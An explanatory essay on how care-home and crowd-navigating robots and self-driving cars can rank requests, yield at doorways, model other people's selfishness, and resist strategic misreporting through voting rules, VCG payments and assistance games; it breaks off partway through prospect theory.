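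The bias varies between models, so designers can't fix it by adding a standard bonus for one group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models by swapping only the patient's gender. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its urgency rating in 12% of cases, mostly to women's disadvantage. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of cases, with a weak tendency to disadvantage men. Among the older models in *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), white men consistently received the lowest priority. Asking those models to reason step by step reduced the differences.

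Copying human decisions would not remove bias either. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) cites studies that found disparities by sex, race, age and income in hospital triage. A better approach is to run the same swap test on the robot before it starts work. If changing only a resident's name or photograph changes their place in the queue, the designers need to find out why and keep that information out of the ranking unless it has a medical use.

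Even "first come, first served" depends on when the robot registers each request. If its speech recognition fails on a resident's accent, or on a voice slurred by a stroke, the robot will record the request late or not at all. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) recommends measuring a robot's performance separately for different groups of people, which could reveal this problem even when the priority rule is fair.

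## How should a robot act when people respond to what it does?

A robot can rank the residents' requests before it moves. At a doorway it may have no such chance, because the other person is deciding too, and each reacts to the other. Suppose the care-home robot is bringing towels into the lounge as Ben walks out, and only one of them fits through the door at a time. Each can go or wait. Game theorists call the value of a result to a party its payoff. In this invented example, the robot's payoff comes first and Ben's second:

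| | Ben goes | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Robot waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The robot's payoffs stand for the interests of whoever is waiting for the towels.

A strategy is a party's plan for what to do, and a best response is the strategy that gives the highest payoff against what the others do. If Ben goes, the robot's best response is to wait, because it gets 1 instead of −10. If Ben waits, its best response is to go, because it gets 3 instead of 0. The same holds for Ben. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone plays a best response to what the others do. The doorway game has two equilibria in which nobody chooses at random: the robot goes and Ben waits, or Ben goes and the robot waits.

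The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. If Ben goes with probability *q*, the robot gets −10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) on average by going and *q* by waiting. These are equal when *q* = 3/14, or about 21%, and the same calculation applies to Ben. If each goes with probability 3/14, they collide in about 4.6% of encounters and both stand still in 62%. Each gets 0.21 on average, less than the 1 that either would get by waiting while the other goes.

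Equilibrium alone does not determine who should yield. Ranking the outcomes by maxsum or maximin doesn't help either. Whoever goes first, the total is 4 and the lower payoff is 1, so both rules produce a tie.

### Moving first

In a Stackelberg game, one party (the leader) moves first, and the other (the follower) sees that move before choosing. The leader picks its move by working out how the follower will respond to each option. If the robot enters the doorway, Ben's best response is to wait, and the robot gets 3. If the robot visibly stops, Ben goes, and the robot gets 1. The robot should therefore go if it leads, but so should Ben if he leads. They collide if both act as leaders, and both wait if they act as followers.

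Leading also works only if the other person notices the robot. Suppose Ben notices it and stops with probability *p*, and otherwise walks into it. Going then gives the robot an expected payoff of 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is more than the 1 it gets from stopping only if *p* is above 11/13, or about 85%. The robot should therefore stop if, for example, Ben is reading a letter as he walks.

The party that adapts faster may become the follower. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) reports experiments in which people did better the faster the AI adapted its moves, while the AI's own costs stayed roughly constant.

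### How signals and conventions settle who goes

When people meet at a doorway, one of them usually slows down, steps aside or says "after you", so they get through without calculating anything. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* makes a similar point about drivers, who communicate implicitly through how their vehicles move and explicitly by honking or signalling.

If the robot says "after you" and Ben believes it, he goes through the door, and the robot's best response is to wait as promised. "I'm coming through" works equally well if Ben believes it. But both would like to say that, and when both do, talking does little to decide who goes first. The robot is more convincing if it is already halfway through the door.

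The other party may also miss the signal. *To Signal or Not to Signal?* models one vehicle deciding whether to join and another deciding whether to block or allow it. The joining vehicle calculates its expected payoff from the probabilities that the other driver is paying attention and intends to let it in.

A convention can settle what each party should do without any signal. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, gives the example of driving on the right. This is the best response when everybody else does it, but driving on the left would work equally well in a country where everybody did that. Similarly, the rule "let people out before you go in" settles who goes first at a door.

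"Robots always give way" is another convention, and probably a good one for a care home. On a crowded pavement, though, a robot that gives way to everybody may never reach its destination. Anyone who knows the convention can also always go first. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* treats this as a cost-benefit calculation, in which people exploit a vehicle that avoids conflict if they gain more than they lose by breaking social rules.

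### Robots that freeze in crowds

A simpler kind of planner treats people as moving obstacles. It predicts each person's path and looks for a route that avoids them all. Trautman and Krause (2010) described in *Unfreezing the robot* how this planner rejects every way forward when the surroundings become too complex, so the robot freezes.

Better predictions alone may not keep a robot from freezing in a dense crowd. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot that knew everyone's exact path could freeze if its software had no model of how people and robots cooperate. There may be no gap for the robot to use until someone makes room.

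In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested such a model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. They put a sun hat on it, partly because diners had hardly noticed an earlier, slimmer version.

The planner first estimates the likely paths of the robot and the people around it. It then lowers the probability of any combination of paths that brings two people, or the robot and a person, too close together. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination and then recalculates. Like a game-theoretic planner, this planner evaluates combinations of moves, so the robot can count on people to make some room. This is not strictly a game, however, because the planner uses no payoffs and looks for no equilibrium.

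| What the planner predicts | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| People and robot making room for each other | 89 | 28% |
| The same, plus where people are likely to be heading | 108 | 19% |

A run was unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody, neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the operator had to stop the robot. The planner that predicted people separately often crept along the walls, where the robot's movements were not precise enough. The full set of 488 runs also included runs under human remote control and runs with a cautious planner that only drove straight ahead when the way was clear. That planner was always safe, but it stopped moving in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

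The gap between 63% and 19% exists partly because the best planner did more of its runs when the cafeteria was fairly empty. If it had faced the same crowds as the 63% planner and kept its own failure rate at each density, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs, which is still about half as often. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all of these planners failed consistently.

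Nishimura (2021), in *Towards Interactive Crowd-aware Robot Navigation Inspired by Social Dilemmas*, gave a simulated robot the further option of sounding a warning so that people would clear a path. The robot learned when to sound it by trial and error, with penalties for warning people nearby and for coming uncomfortably close to them. Without these penalties, a robot might warn people so often that it disrupted their flow and slowed everyone, including itself.

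In 500 test cases with 20 people, this robot reached its goal 91% of the time, compared with 70% for a similar robot that could only dodge. With 10 people, it reached its goal slightly less often than the other robot (90% versus 92%) and collided nearly twice as often. The simulated people were programmed to move away from the warning, but a care-home resident might not hear it, or might suddenly stop in alarm.

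### Cars that plan on the other driver's reply

A car that first predicts other vehicles' paths and then plans around them acts as a permanent follower. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the car the leader instead. As Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, explains, the method has three steps:

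1. People drive in a simulator, and the software infers how much they care about things like lane edges, speed and distance from other cars.
2. For each plan the car might follow, the software calculates the human driver's best response.
3. The car chooses the plan that gives it the best result after that response.

The car then did things that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes so that they moved to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they went first. A user study suggested that these moves could change what real people did.

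In a later version, described in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car also tested how attentive a driver was, or how they drove. For example, it inched forward at an intersection to see whether it could go. The car learned more this way than by only watching the driver. The care-home robot could likewise edge towards the doorway to see whether Ben slows down.

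Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that such methods treat the human as a pure follower who knows the car's plan and fully accommodates it. Real drivers can't see the car's plan for the next several seconds, and they also try to influence the car. A car that relies on them to accommodate it may drive too aggressively.

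Fisac and colleagues therefore split the problem between two planners. The first solves a five-second game in half-second steps, using a simplified model of how the cars move. At each step, the human responds only to the car's current action and might not choose the best response. The second planner works out the car's exact movements for the next half-second, using the first planner's results to judge where the car should end up.

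In their simulation of a two-lane highway, the car came up behind a slower human driver, putting pressure on the driver to change lanes. If the driver didn't, the car overtook. It did this because the researchers had given it a higher target speed and a preference for being ahead. They point out that a designer could also include the comfort and safety of other road users in the car's payoffs.

### Estimating how selfish another driver is

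Drivers often brake to let somebody in, which a model of purely selfish people can't easily explain. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how somebody weighs their own reward against another person's. It is an angle φ, and the person maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

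At 0° only the person's own reward counts, and at 90° only the other's does. For the doorway, Ben's payoffs become:

| Ben's orientation | Angle | Ben goes first | Robot goes first | Both go | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish | 0° | 3 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 2.8 | 2.8 | −14.1 | 0 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 1 | 3 | −10 | 0 |

An altruistic Ben wants the robot to go first, while a selfish Ben wants to go first himself. A prosocial Ben has no preference, so even two considerate parties can get stuck, each waiting for the other. A competitive Ben always goes, and would rather collide than give way, because a collision hurts both equally. Few people behave like that at a doorway, so one shouldn't take the angle too literally at the competitive end of the scale. A single angle also can't describe people who want both parties' payoffs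 to be as close as possible, whom *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* calls equality-seeking.

The car has to infer another driver's angle from their driving. It predicts how that driver would move at each possible angle and picks the angle that best matches what the driver does. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, since in many traffic situations it is unclear who leads.

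Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. They compared its predictions with those of a model in which each driver plans alone and expects the others to keep to their lanes. Treating the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error in predicted positions by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting drivers care about each other, although some of it may have come from giving the model an extra number to adjust.

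The angle seems to measure what a driver is doing at that moment more than a stable personality. In one merge, the second driver at first left too small a gap, and the model rated them selfish. Three seconds later they dropped back, and it rated them more prosocial. After the other car merged, they closed the gap and the model rated them selfish again. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the others.

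*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) studied left turns across oncoming traffic and likewise found that drivers' apparent preferences depended on their task. It also found that drivers could use competitive moves to coordinate. For example, a driver who speeds up to clear a junction may help everyone by showing who will go first.

The car's designers choose how selfish the car itself should be. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) tested six levels of selfishness with 21 people on a simulated highway, where the car and the human driver had to move into each other's lanes. Both merged faster when the car balanced its own reward with the driver's.

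### What happens to the computing cost as people are added

If everyone can only go or wait, two parties have four combinations of actions, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. The number grows much faster when the robot looks several steps ahead. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, calculated that the number of samples a common kind of crowd planner needs grows like 2²ⁿᵀ, where *n* is the number of people and *T* the number of steps. For five people and five steps, that is about a quadrillion samples. Fisac and colleagues limited their planner to one human driver for the same reason.

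The robot can reduce computation by playing a separate two-party game with each person and following the most cautious result. Suppose the care-home robot meets Ana, Ben and Cleo where two corridors cross. It would wait if the result of any of the three games was to wait, even if Ana was already stopping for Cleo. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this method ignores how the other people affect one another. If all the vehicles at an intersection use it, they may all yield and stay stopped.

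Liu and colleagues instead choose which road users to include in one larger game. The car starts with those whose paths cross its own, then adds those whose paths cross theirs, and continues for as many levels as its processor can handle. In their example, the car plays a game with at most five players every 10 milliseconds. Pedestrians walking in parallel count as one player, represented by whoever would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time as the car. The car discards illegal actions before playing and yields if the equilibrium is unsafe. The researchers tested this in simulations of an intersection.

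A neural network can learn much of this before the car sets off. *GameFormer* (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023) builds hierarchical game theory into a network that predicts how road users will interact and plans the car's path.

*Safe mobility support system using crowd mapping and avoidance route planning* (2026) still describes navigating through crowds of pedestrians as extremely challenging, and notes that predicting people's behaviour takes complex computation. Its system uses an AI model that interprets images to find crowds, then plans a route around them. This is often the best choice for a robot that is carrying towels and has no deadline, but it doesn't work when the crowd is in the only corridor.

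### Do self-interested payoffs destroy trust?

Kuipers's main objection concerns the payoffs, which in practice usually represent only each party's own reward. He uses the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately, and each can refuse to testify against the other or agree to do so. The payoffs are years in prison, as negative numbers:

| | Second refuses | Second testifies |
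|---|---|---|
| **First refuses** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **First testifies** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Each prisoner serves one year less by testifying, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to testify, although both would be better off if both refused. This differs from the doorway, where either equilibrium would be acceptable and the difficulty is choosing one.

Suppose two firms' delivery robots share a pavement. If one firm's robots push past pedestrians, that firm saves time, but pedestrians become less willing to make room for any robot. If both firms do this, both may end up slower than if neither had.

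Kuipers argues that self-interested agents that maximise their own gain exploit other people's vulnerability, which destroys trust and therefore the gains from cooperation. A car that cuts in because it predicts that the other driver will brake exploits that driver's caution. If drivers come to expect this, they may stop leaving gaps.

But payoffs can include other people's good. Suppose each prisoner counts a year of the other's sentence as *w* years of their own. If the second prisoner refuses, the first gets −1 − *w* for refusing and −4*w* for testifying. If the second testifies, the first gets −4 for refusing and −3 − 3*w* for testifying. In both cases, refusing is better when *w* is above one third, so fairly limited concern for each other makes cooperation the only equilibrium.

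*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* found that courteous vehicles could also benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. In other simulations that Sadigh describes, average delays in the best equilibrium with altruistic self-driving cars were a quarter of those in the worst selfish equilibrium.

Kuipers accepts that utility could in principle include the welfare of others, but says this is difficult to implement. The driving research has since weakened this objection, because Schwarting and colleagues needed only one angle to include it. But someone still has to choose the angle, and the formula adds one person's reward to another's, which assumes that both are measured on the same scale. If the robot asks people for their payoffs, it also needs them to answer honestly.

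Concern for others doesn't make a robot predictable either. If the towels were slightly more urgent, a robot that maximised total utility would go through the door ahead of Ben. On another day it would stop, and Ben would see no difference between the two situations. Kuipers therefore wants robots to follow social norms, which people can rely on without negotiating each time. He suggests that a robot should act quickly on rules and remembered cases, and use utility calculations afterwards to judge whether it acted well, which seems right for doorways.

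### What the payoffs leave out

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues argue that even unselfish payoffs are not enough. Their example is the trust game. The first player has $100 and can hand over any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to the second player, who can return as much of it as he likes. If the first player hands over $50, the second receives $150, and if he returns $75, she ends up with $125.

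A selfish second player would return nothing, so a first player who expects this would hand over nothing. In experiments, people generally give money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues think one likely reason is that people consider it wrong to keep everything after somebody has trusted them. That judgment depends on what the first player did and risked, as well as on how much money each ends up with.

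Suppose the robot promises to send the elevator straight back, so Dev lets it go first. The robot then keeps the elevator for a second delivery, and Dev waits five extra minutes. He might have waited just as long if the robot had arrived before him, but then it would not have broken a promise.

A designer could subtract points for breaking a promise, and this would probably work for a few familiar promises. Conitzer and colleagues want a more general method. They say a designer can't first write concern for others into the payoffs and then solve the game, because whether an act is a betrayal depends partly on what the players could otherwise have expected. In 2008, Conitzer and two colleagues had proposed a method that solves the game, adjusts the players' preferences based on the solution, and solves it again. In the trust game, the second player comes to want the first to get back at least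 what she handed over. However, this method covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened.

The usual description of a game can also omit a morally important fact. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it to another track, where it will kill someone else. Each choice leads to one death, so the two branches of the game look the same. Many people still think diverting the train is wrong, because it means killing someone instead of allowing a death. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at each decision as the passive one, so that a robot's rules can treat doing harm and allowing it differently. The passive action for a robot at a doorway is presumably to wait, but it is less obvious for a car on a motorway, because a car that does nothing keeps moving.

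## What if people misreport what they want?

A robot that takes people's payoffs into account often has to ask for them, and some people can gain by giving false answers. In the lounge, the honest totals are 19 for Music, 25 for Film and 21 for Quiet, so a robot that follows maxsum shows the film. Suppose the residents score each option from 0 to 10. Ana's true utilities are 6, 5 and 3, but she reports 10, 0 and 0. The totals become 23, 20 and 18, and the robot plays music. Ana gains one point, while the group's true total falls by six.

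The others can exaggerate too. If all five residents give 10 to their favourite and 0 to everything else, Music gets 30 points and the other two options get 10 each. Maxsum is then equivalent to plurality, and the robot chooses Music, which has the lowest true total.

Under maximin, the robot chooses Quiet if everyone is honest, but Ana can change the result with a different lie. If she claims that a quiet afternoon is worth 0 to her, the robot shows the film, which she prefers.

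### Why almost every voting rule rewards some lies

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, states that no voting rule can be strategy-proof and also meet these four conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
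- It always names exactly one winner.
- At least three different options can win.
- No single person always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives an example that fits three of the residents. Suppose only Ana, Dev and Eva are in the lounge, and the robot uses plurality, breaking ties in favour of the option that comes first on its list. Ana votes for Music, Dev for Film and Eva for Quiet. Music is first on the list, so it wins, and Eva gets her least favourite option. If she votes for Film instead, Film wins 2–1.

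The proof depends on what happens when one person changes their ranking. Suppose Ana submits a new ranking and the winner changes from Film to Music. Under a strategy-proof rule, her old ranking must have put Film above Music and her new one must put Music above Film. Otherwise, someone who truly held one of these rankings would gain by submitting the other. So if Ana only moves Quiet up or down her list, the winner can't switch between Film and Music.

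This is close to Arrow's independence condition. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan uses it to turn any strategy-proof rule into a collective ranking. To compare two options, he moves both to the top of everyone's list and sees which one wins. The resulting ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator, and so does the original rule.

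Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard derived his result from a broader theorem that covers other ways of reporting preferences.

Not every strategic vote is objectionable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dowding and van Hees argue that voting for a compromise is sincere enough when the voter really does prefer it to the likely winner, as Eva does. But Conitzer and Walsh list several harms from strategic voting in general. An option that many people like can lose because everyone expects it to lose, and nobody finds out how popular it was. People who know less about the others' votes also cast less effective votes, and in a care home these would often be residents with poor memory or hearing.

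For some voting rules, a computer may take impractically long to find a successful lie when there are many options. This doesn't protect the vote in the lounge, where Eva has only six possible rankings to consider.

### Charging people for changing the result

One way around the theorem is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people money for the effect of their reports on everyone else. Vickrey studied auctions in 1961, and Clarke and Groves studied public projects such as bridges in the early 1970s (Milgrom 2012, *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*).

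Suppose each point of utility is worth £1 to every resident. The robot then follows three steps:

1. It asks everyone for their utilities and picks the option with the highest total.
2. For each resident, it leaves out that person's report and finds the option that would be best for the other four.
3. It charges the resident the difference between the others' total for that option and their total for the option it actually picked.

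| Resident left out | Others' total for Music | Others' total for Film | Others' total for Quiet | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 13 | 20 | 18 | £0 |
| Ben | 13 | 20 | 18 | £0 |
| Cleo | 13 | 21 | 18 | £0 |
| Dev | 18 | 16 | 17 | £2 |
| Eva | 19 | 23 | 13 | £0 |

If everyone reports honestly, only Dev pays. Without him, the robot would choose Music, which is worth £18 to the others, while Film is worth only £16 to them. Dev pays the £2 difference and is still better off, with £9 − £2 = £7 instead of the £1 he would get from Music.

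If Ana now reports 10, 0 and 0, Music wins. The others' reports total 13 for Music and 20 for Film, so she pays £7 to gain one point. Dev also can't save money by claiming to like the film less, because his payment depends only on what the others report, unless he understates so much that Film loses.

The mechanism works because it gives each person the same goal as the robot. Ana's result is her own utility for the chosen option, plus the others' total for it, minus an amount she can't influence. She therefore wants the robot to pick the option with the highest total, and it can do that only if she tells it her true utilities. The same reasoning applies when residents bid for the robot's next errand. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the errand is worth to them.

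However, the guarantee holds only when one person lies alone. If Ana and Ben both report 10, 0 and 0, Music wins by 27 to 15. Music would still win if either of their reports were removed, so neither of them pays anything.

### Why payments suit few homes or wards

Nisan notes that treating money as a measure of how much people value things is an assumption, though often a reasonable one. It is a bad assumption when some residents are much richer than others. A wealthy resident might pay £10 to avoid mild boredom, while a poor one can't afford £1 to avoid real distress. The robot would then maximise a total in pounds that is a bad measure of the residents' welfare. On a hospital ward, payments would also let patients buy priority over people in greater need.

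If the home divides Dev's £2 among the other residents, Ana has a new reason to lie. By claiming that Music is worth 7 to her, she raises Dev's payment to £3 and still pays nothing herself. To avoid this, the home would have to spend the money on something that didn't reward residents for one another's payments.

### Tokens, turns and room temperature

A home could replace money with tokens and give everyone the same number, say ten a week. If the robot charged tokens the way it charged pounds, Dev would pay two for the film, and Ana's lie would cost her seven, leaving her three for the rest of the week.

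Tokens treat rich and poor alike, but they are a less exact deterrent than money, because a token is worth only what it can buy later. If tokens expire on Sunday night, Ana loses nothing by spending seven on Sunday afternoon. Equal budgets also give people who hardly care about the outcome as much influence as people who care a great deal. The "exchange of weight" rule in the hotel simulation used limited budgets too, but its simulated guests were always honest, so the results don't show whether budgets discourage lying.

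Taking turns, or drawing a name at random each day, removes the incentive to misreport almost completely, because only one resident's wishes count each day. Conitzer and Walsh note that, with three or more options, any strategy-proof rule that never picks an option when everybody prefers another must choose one person, possibly at random, and follow their wishes. In the lounge, this lowers the total. If each resident always picks their favourite, the average is 20.6 a day, compared with 25 under maxsum with honest reports.

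When preferences are single-peaked, as they usually are for room temperature, the robot can remove the incentive to misreport by using the median of the reported ideals. Suppose the residents' ideal temperatures are 19, 20, 21, 23 and 25 °C. If the robot sets the average, 21.6 °C, Dev, whose ideal is 23, can report 30 and get 23. If it sets the median, 21 °C, reporting 30 changes nothing, because Dev is already above the middle. He could move the median only by reporting less than 21, which would make the room even colder.

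Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median and some related rules are strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. With an even number of people, the robot should always use the lower of the two middle values or always use the higher, because averaging them would again let the people in the middle gain by exaggerating.

Choosing the median also removes Ana's reason to lie about the three activities, but the result is Music, which has the lowest total utility. The robot can't make preferences single-peaked by rejecting rankings that don't fit, because that would force some people to misreport.

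### Learning from what people do

A robot could watch what people choose instead of asking them what they want, but a demonstration can be as misleading as a false report. With one person, this problem is called an assistance game. The robot acts for someone whose payoffs it doesn't know at first, and because the two share a goal, that person has every reason to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the problem to several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each person cares about their own and so may have a reason to mislead it.

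Suppose a robot learns how long to play music by averaging what two residents do when they control the speaker. Ana wants 60 minutes and Eva wants 20, so if both act on what they want, the robot will settle on 40. But if Ana leaves the music on for 100 minutes, the average becomes 60, which is what she wants.

The researchers tested a more complex version of this in a simulated grid with two people and one robot. The robot inferred a single set of goals from both people's paths. When their tastes overlapped, the second person did best by taking the path they actually preferred. When the first person cared only about something the second didn't value, the second person did better by taking a different path. In a follow-up that December, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that a computer can quickly find the most effective misleading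 demonstration against a common family of learning methods.

But Ana's trick makes her sit through 40 minutes more music than she wants. The first paper studies this drawback with a "bandit" model, named after slot machines, in which each option is an arm that somebody can pull. The people take turns operating the robot. Each person knows how much reward every option gives them, but the robot sees only what they choose. After everyone has had the same number of turns, the robot chooses an option itself.

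A robot can learn all it needs from one person who always picks their favourite option, but with two such people it can miss the best compromise, even though both choose honestly. Suppose one person's rewards for three options are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person ever picks it. Fickinger and colleagues proved that in such cases the robot's losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

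When people are strategic, the model limits how much anyone can gain by lying. Suppose Ana gets 13 turns and the robot then chooses once, based on what each resident picked most often. Each time she picks something other than Music, she loses at least one point. If she does so on most of her turns, she loses at least seven, while the robot's single choice is worth at most six to her. She therefore does better by always choosing Music. In general, a person cannot gain from this kind of lying if their number of turns is more than twice their highest reward divided by the gap between their best and second-best rewards. That means more than 12 turns for Ana but only four for Dev, who has a much clearer favourite.

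This protection is weakest when the robot makes many choices, which is also when it would be most useful. If the robot went on to choose for 100 afternoons instead of one, a successful lie could be worth 100 times as much, and by the same calculation Ana would need more than 1,200 turns. The December paper calls an arrangement "collegial" if people get a large enough share of their rewards from their own actions. If all rewards are whole numbers no higher than *M* (9 in the lounge), no one gains by lying when people care more than *M* times as much about their own demonstration as about what the robot does afterwards.

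Even a smaller stake in their own vote gives people less reason to lie. Suppose a voter's rewards from three options are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters have split between the second and third options. Under plurality with random tie-breaking, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while voting for the second option guarantees 0.4. If people also receive the option they vote for, the honest vote is worth 0.83 (0.5 + 0.33) and the dishonest one 0.8 (0.4 + 0.4). Fickinger and colleagues calculated that, across all possible rewards for three options, adding this personal reward reduces the share of people who could ever gain by lying from a third to a ninth.

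### A mechanism that draws out whole rankings

To find compromises, the robot has to learn more than people's favourites. Fickinger and colleagues propose that everybody choose an option in each round, and that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't picked it before. An option earns 1 point from each person who picks it in the first round, ½ point in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on. After each round there is a small chance that the robot stops and picks an option completely at random, and these chances add up to one half over all the rounds. If the robot never stops early, it picks an option with a probability proportional to its points. People who prefer good things sooner and know that the process may end at any time have a reason to pick their options from best to worst.

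The researchers measured the mechanism by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible total to the mechanism's average total. They proved that distortion grows no faster than √(*M* log *M*), where *M* is now the number of options. A robot that picked at random could have a distortion of *M*. With 100 options, that is roughly 21 for the mechanism and 100 for random choice, although the figure of 21 leaves out a constant factor.

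With only three options, the guarantee is of little use. In the lounge, Music would get 3.67 points, Film 3 and Quiet 2.5. With the chance of stopping early included, the average total utility would be 21.6, slightly less than the 21.7 from choosing at random. Getting honest rankings this way loses a lot of utility, so the mechanism seems better suited to long lists of options than to choosing an afternoon activity.

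### How often do people game a machine?

The theorems show when people could gain by lying, but they may not notice or care. To lie successfully, they usually need to know what the others want. That is difficult in a national election, but five people who share a lounge every day probably know one another's tastes well.

People adapt to systems that learn from them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants, even older ones, changed their behaviour when they believed this would bring better recommendations. In a follow-up survey, people said they also did this on the platforms they use, sometimes to help the algorithm and sometimes to hide information from it. These users were shaping their own recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would mislead a robot to a neighbour's disadvantage.

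Fickinger and colleagues give the more hostile example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations. In 2016, pranksters took less than 24 hours to teach it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. Residents who lie to a shared robot could also face consequences if their neighbours find out.

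People can also manipulate a robot by saying less. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models two people who decide how much to tell an AI that represents them in a joint decision, when telling it more has some drawback. If their preferences conflict, one person revealing more can lead the other to do the same. When they want the same thing, each has a reason to say less and rely on the other. The result is theoretical, but it suggests a problem for the lounge. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all like music but each relies on the other two to answer, the robot may conclude that nobody wants it.

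The care-home robot could start by trusting what residents tell it and comparing their answers with what they do. If Ana scores the film 0 every week but always stays to the end, the robot should give her scores less weight or ask her about them.

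## What does behavioural economics tell a robot about people?

Behavioural economics describes how people choose, so it can help a robot make sense of them, for example when their answers and actions don't match. If Ana scores the film 0 and then stays to the end, she may have lied, misjudged what she would enjoy, or disliked getting up once she had settled into her chair. A robot that assumes people always choose what is best for them can't tell these explanations apart. The robot still needs a goal from somewhere else, because knowing how people choose doesn't by itself determine what is right.

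### Noisy choices and short chains of reasoning

The simplest departure from perfect choice is random error. In the logit model, people usually pick the option with the highest utility but sometimes pick another, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(option) = exp(θ × its utility) ÷ the sum of exp(θ × utility) over all the options

Here exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*, and θ measures how consistently the person chooses. If θ is 0, they choose at random. If θ is 1, Ana, whose utilities are 6, 5 and 3, picks Music about 71% of the time and Film 26%. Dev picks Film more than 99% of the time, because his other options are much worse. The robot should therefore hardly change its view of Ana's tastes if she chooses Film one afternoon, but if Dev refuses Film, something has probably changed.

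A robot can't tell strong preferences from consistent choosing by looking at choices alone, because doubling all of Dev's utilities changes the predictions exactly as doubling his θ would. The same was true for the Moral Machine voters.

People also differ in how far they think ahead. In level-k models, a level-0 person acts without considering the other party, and a person at each higher level plays the best response to the level below. Suppose a level-0 person at the doorway goes or waits at random. Against such a person, going is worth −3.5 on average and waiting 0.5, so a level-1 person waits. A level-2 person expects this and goes. Two level-1 people therefore both wait, and two level-2 people collide. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each party's expectations about the other are correct, which is a strong assumption for strangers who meet once at a door.

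In laboratory guessing games, most people seem to reason only one or two steps ahead. If the robot thinks Ben must be level 1 or level 2, it should go only if it is at least 79% sure that he is level 1, because a collision is far worse than a delay.

### Gains, losses and distorted odds

Neither model explains why people turn down good gambles. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, describe a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100.

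Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, explains such choices with two changes to the usual calculation. It measures each result as a gain or loss from a reference point, often whatever the person has now, and gives it this value:

- a gain of *x* is worth *x*^α
- a loss of *x* is worth −λ*x*^β

Tversky and Kahneman estimated α and β at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. A gain of 10 is then worth 7.6 and a loss of 10 is worth −17.1. This extra weight on losses is called loss aversion.

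The theory also replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)
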